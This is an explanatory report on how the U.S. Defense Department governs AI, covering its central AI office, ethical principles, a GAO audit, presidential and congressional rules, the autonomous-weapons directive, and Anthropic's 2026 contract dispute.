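# The U.S. Department of Defense (Department of War) and advanced AI

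## Who makes the Pentagon's AI rules, and who enforces them?

The United States Department of Defense runs the country's armed forces and the intelligence, research and purchasing agencies that support them. People call it the Pentagon, after its headquarters outside Washington. It has funded research on artificial intelligence since the 1960s. It now also builds AI systems, buys access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available) from commercial companies, and writes the rules for how its people may use them, including in war.

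The department has only a rough count of the ways it uses AI. In February 2026, officials knew of 378 "use cases", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is a specific situation in which some part of the department uses AI. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

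Congress writes some of the rules for military AI into the defense authorization act it passes every year. The president issues orders and memoranda. The secretary of defense signs directives and strategies, a central AI office turns them into guidance, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and many smaller agencies are supposed to carry it all out. No outside regulator can inspect a military AI system and forbid its use. The closest thing to a veto is within the department, where Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires top officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

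### Two names, and three bodies to know

Executive Order 14347, dated September 5, 2025, gave the Department of Defense the secondary designation "Department of War," and its leaders took matching titles. Steve Feinberg, for example, is the deputy secretary of defense and uses "Deputy Secretary of War" as a secondary title, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The name in statute is still Department of Defense, and changing it takes an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* for the news site DefenseScoop. The secretary of defense and the "Secretary of War" are the same person, so a memo signed under the newer title can use powers that Congress gave to the secretary of defense.

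Three bodies are often involved in the department's AI work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research, usually years before any purchase. The Defense Innovation Unit contracts with commercial companies, many of them new to military work, to adapt existing products quickly. The central AI office, which has had three names in eight years, matters most for the rules because it sets department-wide AI policy. It also supplies shared tools.

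### The central office

In 2018 the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI across the military services. In December 2021 it created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to the deputy secretary. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*, a memo from Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, put the center under that officer, along with a team of software specialists called the Defense Digital Service. In 2022 the department dissolved the center into the new office, and "CDAO" came to mean both the officer and the office.

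The DoD Inspector General found that as of June 2024 the directive and instruction meant to define the CDAO's job were still drafts, which left the rest of the department without a clear account of its responsibilities. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's study of how the services buy AI, quotes the directive that was eventually issued, which made the CDAO the principal officer for "accelerating the adoption" of data, analytics and AI. GAO notes that the directive also gave the CDAO primary oversight of AI policy. One office therefore has to push AI into use and ensure that people use it responsibly. The department has always maintained that these goals support each other, but they compete for the same staff.

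On August 14, 2025, Feinberg moved the office down a level, placing it under the under secretary for research and engineering. He presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for faster adoption. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, replied that it had let the office work faster and focus on delivering capability, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He may well be right about delivery, but that leaves open whether an office that no longer reports to the deputy secretary has the standing to correct a military service.

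*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump's executive order of September 29, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The CDAO therefore became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil.

Very little changed in law. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that existing legal definitions of AI stand for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out on November 28, to draft a new legal definition. Rewriting the statutes is up to Congress. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The name doesn't mark a technical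 milestone either. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human ability, whereas the order applies it to whatever AI an agency already has.

The new website's leadership page lists only two officials, Stanley and Mapes. Earlier versions named a range of officials, and the order's reported terms did not call for removing names. In late November, Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell Vincent who directs the program for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for fusing intelligence and helping commanders choose targets. An anonymous source said that the previous director had left and that several other senior posts were empty. A contractor, congressional aide or soldier with a question about Maven can no longer look up who is responsible for it.

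### The five principles

The oldest general AI rules in this office's care are the five AI ethical principles. They started with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists and academics that advises the secretary of defense. The board published its proposal in October 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted an amended version in February 2020. In the adopted version:

- Responsible means that the department's people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
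- Equitable means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable means that the relevant staff understand the technology and how its makers developed it, and that other people can audit the methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable means that each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over the system's whole life.
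- Governable means that engineers design the system to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage it or switch it off if it starts behaving in ways nobody intended.

Esper's version is a little softer than the board's. The board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the *outcomes* of AI systems as well as for their development and use, and that word dropped out. The board also wrote of avoiding unintended bias, where the department promises to minimize it. (In fairness, nobody knows how to remove bias altogether, so "minimize" may just be the more honest verb.)

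Language this general is hard to enforce until it is applied to a particular system. Suppose a contractor's software for identifying military vehicles in drone video marks a farm truck as a missile launcher.

To satisfy "traceable", the engineer must have kept enough records for an investigator to work backwards from the error. Those records must show which version of the model was running, which images it learned from, who labeled them and under what instructions, and how it scored on civilian trucks in testing. If all the training footage came from a desert in summer, the records must show that too. The analyst at the screen also needs enough training to read the output, for example to know that a confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. The department's test manual has a form for some of these records, a "Data Card" that describes a dataset, but Courtney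 found no binding standard for its structure.

"Governable" concerns the system while it runs. The engineer has to build in a way to detect conditions that differ from those in the tests, such as snow, new camouflage or a different camera, and to warn the analyst. The analyst needs a control that takes the detector offline without cutting the video feed, and the program office needs a way to pull a faulty version from every unit that has it. An off switch can keep the software from marking a second truck, which records can't do, but records are still needed to find out why it marked the first.

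Traceability gets much harder when the department buys a model from a vendor, because its engineers can't examine training records that the vendor doesn't share. An Air Force respondent told GAO's auditors that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

### Turning principles into tasks

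In May 2021 Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and set six "tenets" for putting them into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI "ecosystem" of partners and shared tools, and the workforce. Requirements are what officials write down, before the military buys something, about what it must be able to do. The contractor need not deliver anything they leave out, so a principle that never makes it into the requirements has little effect on the product.

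In 2022, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an organization or office. Some were simple, such as one of the first the department finished, which had each component (a military service or defense agency) appoint or hire a responsible AI lead. Others involved building the tools and processes to apply the principles from design to retirement. Hicks presented the work as a way to adopt AI faster, arguing that people hesitate to adopt software they do not trust. She also said that one ethics review before purchase, or a box to tick before fielding, would not be enough.

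Under the Pathway, the central office leads and issues guidance, while each component carries out the work with money and people it finds itself. Officials described this to GAO as a "federated, collaborative approach". A 2023 strategy on data and AI adoption loosened the arrangement further by having components carry out the strategy according to maturity levels they assessed themselves. This matters a lot for enforcement, because it leaves the central office to advise, coordinate and track progress, provided it has the staff.

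### What the auditors found

In its report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill, the Senate committee asked GAO to find out how this was working. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO examined the central office's records, interviewed officials, and surveyed ten components: the five armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each component answered questions about one AI use case between June 12 and August 14, 2025. GAO cautioned that ten selected cases cannot show how common any problem is across the department.

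The findings about the central office do not depend on that sample. A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist. The office had filled three of them as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), published in Defense News. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured after its 2025 move. This gives some support to the analysts who disliked the move, at least on oversight, although the figures do not show how many of the positions were vacant before it. By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort remained incomplete.

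The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are meant to exchange information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny, four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their Pathway tasks, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from other components' practices while building their own governance structure. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO thinks it could easily stop meeting again.

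The survey answers were better on formal oversight structures than on the AI systems themselves. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities. But EconoTimes also reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the responsible AI tenets, and that four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. That last answer is probably the most worrying, because the "governable" principle assumes that someone will notice when a system misbehaves and needs to be switched off. A Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

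Some of these were weapons projects. Eisner (2026), in the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, cites cases involving target recognition and counter-camouflage. This doesn't mean that any given system is unsafe, since a program can test thoroughly without using the tenets' vocabulary. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as operationally effective AI, and that good testing serves both. On that view, a program is worrying if it has neither identified its risks nor planned to monitor them, whatever it calls that work.

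GAO made two recommendations to the secretary: have the CDAO issue a charter for the council, and address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division. The department agreed to both by email. GAO lists both as open, with no completion date, and it cannot compel the department to act. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations about AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department had supplied a corrective action plan in August 2024 for one of those, on workforce planning and consistent AI terminology, but GAO still rated the matter only partially addressed.

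The policy was also changing during the audit. Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" force, defined "responsible AI" to include models free of vendors' usage limits. According to Courtney, it also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The five principles and the Pathway are department policy and no statute requires them, so on a plain reading the board could waive them.

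### Instructions from the president and Congress

The department cannot waive orders from above as easily. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. Its main purpose is to speed up their adoption of AI. Agencies are to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay", adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and remove unnecessary barriers.

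The memorandum also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to what "governable" has required since 2020. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. No company may be able to disable or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

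The memorandum left much of the detail to follow-up documents with deadlines. By September 3, 2026, the secretary was to update Directive 3000.09, and other officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules will be secret. Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI were due for White House review by October 3. Like most such memoranda, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It is enforced through the chain of command, up to the president.

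NSPM-11 also rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". Biden's memorandum sought faster procurement too, and it required a framework for AI governance and risk management, as ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* reported at the time. That framework banned some uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra safeguards for other "high-impact" uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum attributes the change to "ideological mandates" that slowed adoption and to dangerous dependence on single vendors.

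Opinions differ on how much was lost. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging-technology policy, found more continuity than change in the policy and welcomed its language on human accountability, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, pointed to a change in who does the testing. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. The new memorandum moves testing inside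 the national security agencies and makes it a contract term. This gives the tester more leverage over the company, but it also puts the tester on the same side as the customer. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

Congress has already written some of the Pentagon's AI rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance. According to Courtney, the policy must address threats such as tampering with a model, extracting a copy of it, and prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in text that the model reads). A companion section requires a security framework for AI that builds on the department's existing cybersecurity rules, including its certification program for contractors. Other provisions call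 for AI material in mandatory cybersecurity training and for AI "sandboxes", which are closed environments for trying systems out.

Section 1533, the provision closest to enforcement, required the secretary to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. That duty is statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The act requires security and governance, while Hegseth's strategy requires new models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney complains that neither explains how a program manager can do both when approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months.

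Section 1535 of the act also required the secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee is to study AI more advanced than today's systems, including the technical routes that might lead to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It must also assess rival countries' progress and develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems that keeps a human able to override them. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

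## When may a weapon attack without a further human decision?

A U.S. weapon may choose and attack targets by itself if senior officials have approved it for that, or if it belongs to one of a few categories exempt from their approval. Directive 3000.09 sets these conditions. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, which is often called keeping a human "in the loop" in debates about military AI.

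### Which text applies

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave the secretary until September 3 to update it and ordered a review every year after that, but as of early December, the 2023 version is still the latest one available to the public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have a new version that it has not released. Congress should be able to tell which, because the defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

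A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

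### Who selects the target

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the Department of Defense's directive, bases its definitions on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes a weapon that an operator watches and can stop, since the attack goes ahead unless someone steps in.

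A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself on the final approach. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a missile against "that column on the road" has therefore selected the target, while one who sends it against "any tank of this type in the valley" has left the selection to the missile.

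The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading it also excludes software like Maven that recommends targets but does not fire weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The department must design both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the U.S. delegation said that the right level varies with the weapon, its functions and the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where to send a weapon, what it may target and for how long.

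A weapon must also complete its attack within limits, including time and area, that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, for instance by jamming or using decoys. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software using new data. Software changes made after the main operational tests require further testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor its design and operating environment for changes that require more tests.

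The rules don't specify a failure rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. This is reasonable, since a standard based on safety alone would favor a weapon that never fires. But it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable, and they need good test data to do so. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

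### The senior review

Unless an exemption applies, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose staff handle purchasing and upkeep, must also approve it before fielding.

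Before development, the officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They must also verify that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, they check for completed tests, a full legal review, trained operators, a system for monitoring the weapon in use, and proof that engineers can correct unintended behavior fast enough.

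Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only "materiel" (equipment, not people) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, with the same limit on targets.
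- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic jamming.

These weapons still go through ordinary purchasing approval, testing and legal review. The service or agency behind a project can ask a working group of Pentagon officials whether the weapon needs the senior review, but the directive doesn't require it to. If it doesn't ask, it should document its own finding that the weapon is exempt.

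In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may also ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and does not require a review afterwards.

### Three weapons under the rules

A Navy ship carries a radar-guided gun, such as the Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react, so a sailor puts the gun in automatic mode, and from then on it detects, tracks and fires by itself. That makes it an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from the senior review because the crew can stop it, it fires at objects, and it is defending a ship with people aboard. The department's dictionary counts aircraft and ships as objects ("materiel"), so the gun might still kill the crew of an attacking plane. The exemption depends on how the gun is used, so the same gun would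 need the review if someone mounted it on a truck to find and attack enemy vehicles by itself.

Suppose an operator watching drone video marks one armored vehicle and sends the drone into it. Jamming cuts the radio link for the last kilometer, and onboard software keeps the drone on course. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the vehicle, so it needs no senior review, no matter how sophisticated its guidance is. If the software loses the vehicle and locks onto a bus, that counts as an unintended engagement under the directive, which testing is supposed to make rare.

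The operator of the last drone draws a box on a map and orders the drone to destroy any air-defense radar inside. The drone finds three radars and attacks one. Because "any air-defense radar" is a class of target, the drone selected the specific radar itself, which makes it autonomous. It is not defending anything, so no exemption applies and it must pass the senior review twice. Once it has passed, a commander may launch it without anyone approving the individual strike. If the department later wants it to attack trucks, or to fly over a city when the reviewers approved it for open desert, the change is probably substantial enough to require a new review.

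The last two drones could be the same aircraft with different software. A drone that has both modes needs the review even if its operators mostly choose the targets themselves. A software update that adds the second mode to an existing drone also triggers the review.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 version of the directive kept the basic approach of the 2012 original. In its release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the department presented the new version as a continuation of its commitments, and its news account attributed the changes to advances in technology. Most of the additions tighten or clarify the rules. The new version limits attacks by area as well as time, adds the AI ethical principles, creates the working group, and specifies when a modified weapon needs a new review.

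A few changes loosened the rules. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new. The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new version's standard is "sufficient confidence". The new version also omits the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves if communications fail. This omission probably matters little, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need the review.

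The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but it does not cover a separate paragraph that still requires each service to conduct legal reviews of its weapons. The waiver can, however, remove the check by senior officials that the legal review took place.

### The critics and the department's defense

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticized the 2023 text soon after it came out, objecting that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to restrain anyone. They favor a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. They also objected to the waiver and to the directive's limit to one department. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or domestic law enforcement agencies.

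Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads it as a procedure that requires senior officials to review the hard cases before anyone builds or uses the weapons. In his reading, it neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, also told reporters that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

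The critics and Scharre mostly agree about what the text means but disagree about whether a procedure is enough, which depends a lot on the people running it. A flexible standard makes sense when one directive has to cover both a ship's gun and a loitering drone, but it is much less reassuring when outsiders cannot see how officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review, or even which ones would.

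Congress has since demanded some of this information. The defense act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 added a section on notifying Congress of waivers and added legal reviews to the reporting rules, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This partly answers the objection about waivers, because Congress is told about them, but it does not limit their use.

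The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would write the senior review into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not set it aside. It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. A new repository would collect failures and near misses. Most of this text came from two senior Democrats, and Republicans on the committee accepted it. The House committee's version is less detailed and mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. In July the Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

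### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The order to revise the directive reopened an argument about what it should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the department should treat the software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right and change the definition to match. The chain consists of the linked programs that carry information from sensors through target selection to a weapon.

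Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, picks out a building, recommends a missile, and shows an officer an "approve" button. If the officer presses it after two seconds, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. The directive requires operators to keep control over the decision, but it includes no test of whether they had the time or information to disagree. By contrast, a drone that finds a radar by itself in an empty desert needs six senior approvals, though it may well be less dangerous.

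In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means, but argues for updating the existing definitions rather than overhauling them. If redefinition made every targeting program a weapon system, the same few officials would have far more to review. The wording also matters outside the Pentagon, since Anthropic refuses to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, and the scope of that refusal depends on what counts as one.

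### The UN talks and the Political Declaration

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The United States has long held that the existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. In 2021 the United States, Russia and India were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

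Support for a treaty grew in 2026. At a session that ended in March, the number of states ready to negotiate from the chair's draft text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. On September 4 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, ending three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to delegates.

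At the treaty's review conference in November, the 128 member countries agreed to keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked a formal negotiating mandate, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers like the United States and Russia watered down the agreement. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. For now, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons limits what the Pentagon may build.

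The American alternative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Its commitments resemble the Pentagon's own rules and include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and bans no weapon. It may still be useful, because countries that would never sign a ban can agree on how to test a weapon, but it does not restrain countries that have not endorsed it.

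### Nuclear weapons

Unlike Directive 3000.09, U.S. nuclear policy requires a human in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear strategy, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to the warnings and assessments that reach the president beforehand.

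The commitment has a weak legal basis. It comes from the previous administration, and a president can change such a policy without Congress. The first version of the Political Declaration had a similar pledge, but the November 2023 revision dropped it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded a similar ban in Biden's AI framework. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit by statute the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that.

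### Reviewing weapons by the thousand

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Press accounts around the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds, but an exact count is hard to establish because much about the program is secret. One of the few purchases the department named was the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition whose operator picks the target on a screen. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous, so buying it in bulk would have added little work for the senior review.

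The plans have since grown. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

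The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for its "initial operational capability", when it can begin work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The department is to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. A new unified combatant command needs authorization from Congress, and the planners are due to discuss its powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo. The Senate committee's draft calls for its own version, a robotics and autonomous systems command, so at least some senators support the idea. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the force, careers, Congress and the commander, but not weapons reviews.

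Officials approve a design, not each copy, so a hundred thousand identical drones need only one approval to develop and one to field. Frequent design changes are harder for the review to handle than large numbers. Cheap drones are useful partly because engineers can rewrite their software in days when an enemy finds a new way to jam them, and the directive calls for rapid reprogramming. Yet a substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected countermeasures can require two more rounds of senior approval, and the directive sets no deadline for finishing them.

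A program manager can legitimately avoid the delay in several ways. The manager can seek approval at the start for a range of targets and conditions broad enough to cover later changes, keep an operator choosing the targets, conclude that an update is not substantial, or ask one of the senior officials to request a waiver. Congress should now hear about the waivers. A lenient reading of "substantial" would be much harder to spot, because the people who want to field the weapon are usually the first to decide whether it needs a review.

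## May an AI company limit how the military uses its model?

An AI company may offer its model to the Pentagon with conditions, and the Pentagon may refuse to buy on those terms. The law is less clear on what else the Pentagon may do to a company that won't drop its conditions. In 2026 one federal court ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for refusing to drop them. A month later another court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude.

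### From Google's protest to the 2025 contracts

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

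OpenAI and Google have both dropped bans like this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that companies and governments should work together so that democracies lead in AI.

In June 2025 the department gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to the same amount each. The agreements funded prototypes for both combat and office work, including AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered work to integrate AI across the department, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*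 (2026). That ruling, issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27, gives the fullest public account of the later dispute.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
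- Ender's Foundry builds AI-driven combat simulations.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence. The memo promises "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which could mean almost anything.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial frontier models, at all classification levels.
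- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for administrative work.

Each project has a single leader and reports monthly, and its intended users were to give a first demonstration within six months. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend.

The memo's passage on "Responsible AI" promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of vendor usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". It does not mention the five ethical principles. The memo gave the central AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. It gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department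 contract for AI services.

That clause sets no limits beyond the law, and the law permits many uses. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so a vendor that signed the clause can't object under its contract if the department puts its model in one. Government agencies can also lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers. An analyst might once have needed weeks to combine one person's location records, purchases and social media posts, but a model could do it for millions of people. If Congress or the department later loosens a rule, the permitted uses expand without any new negotiation.

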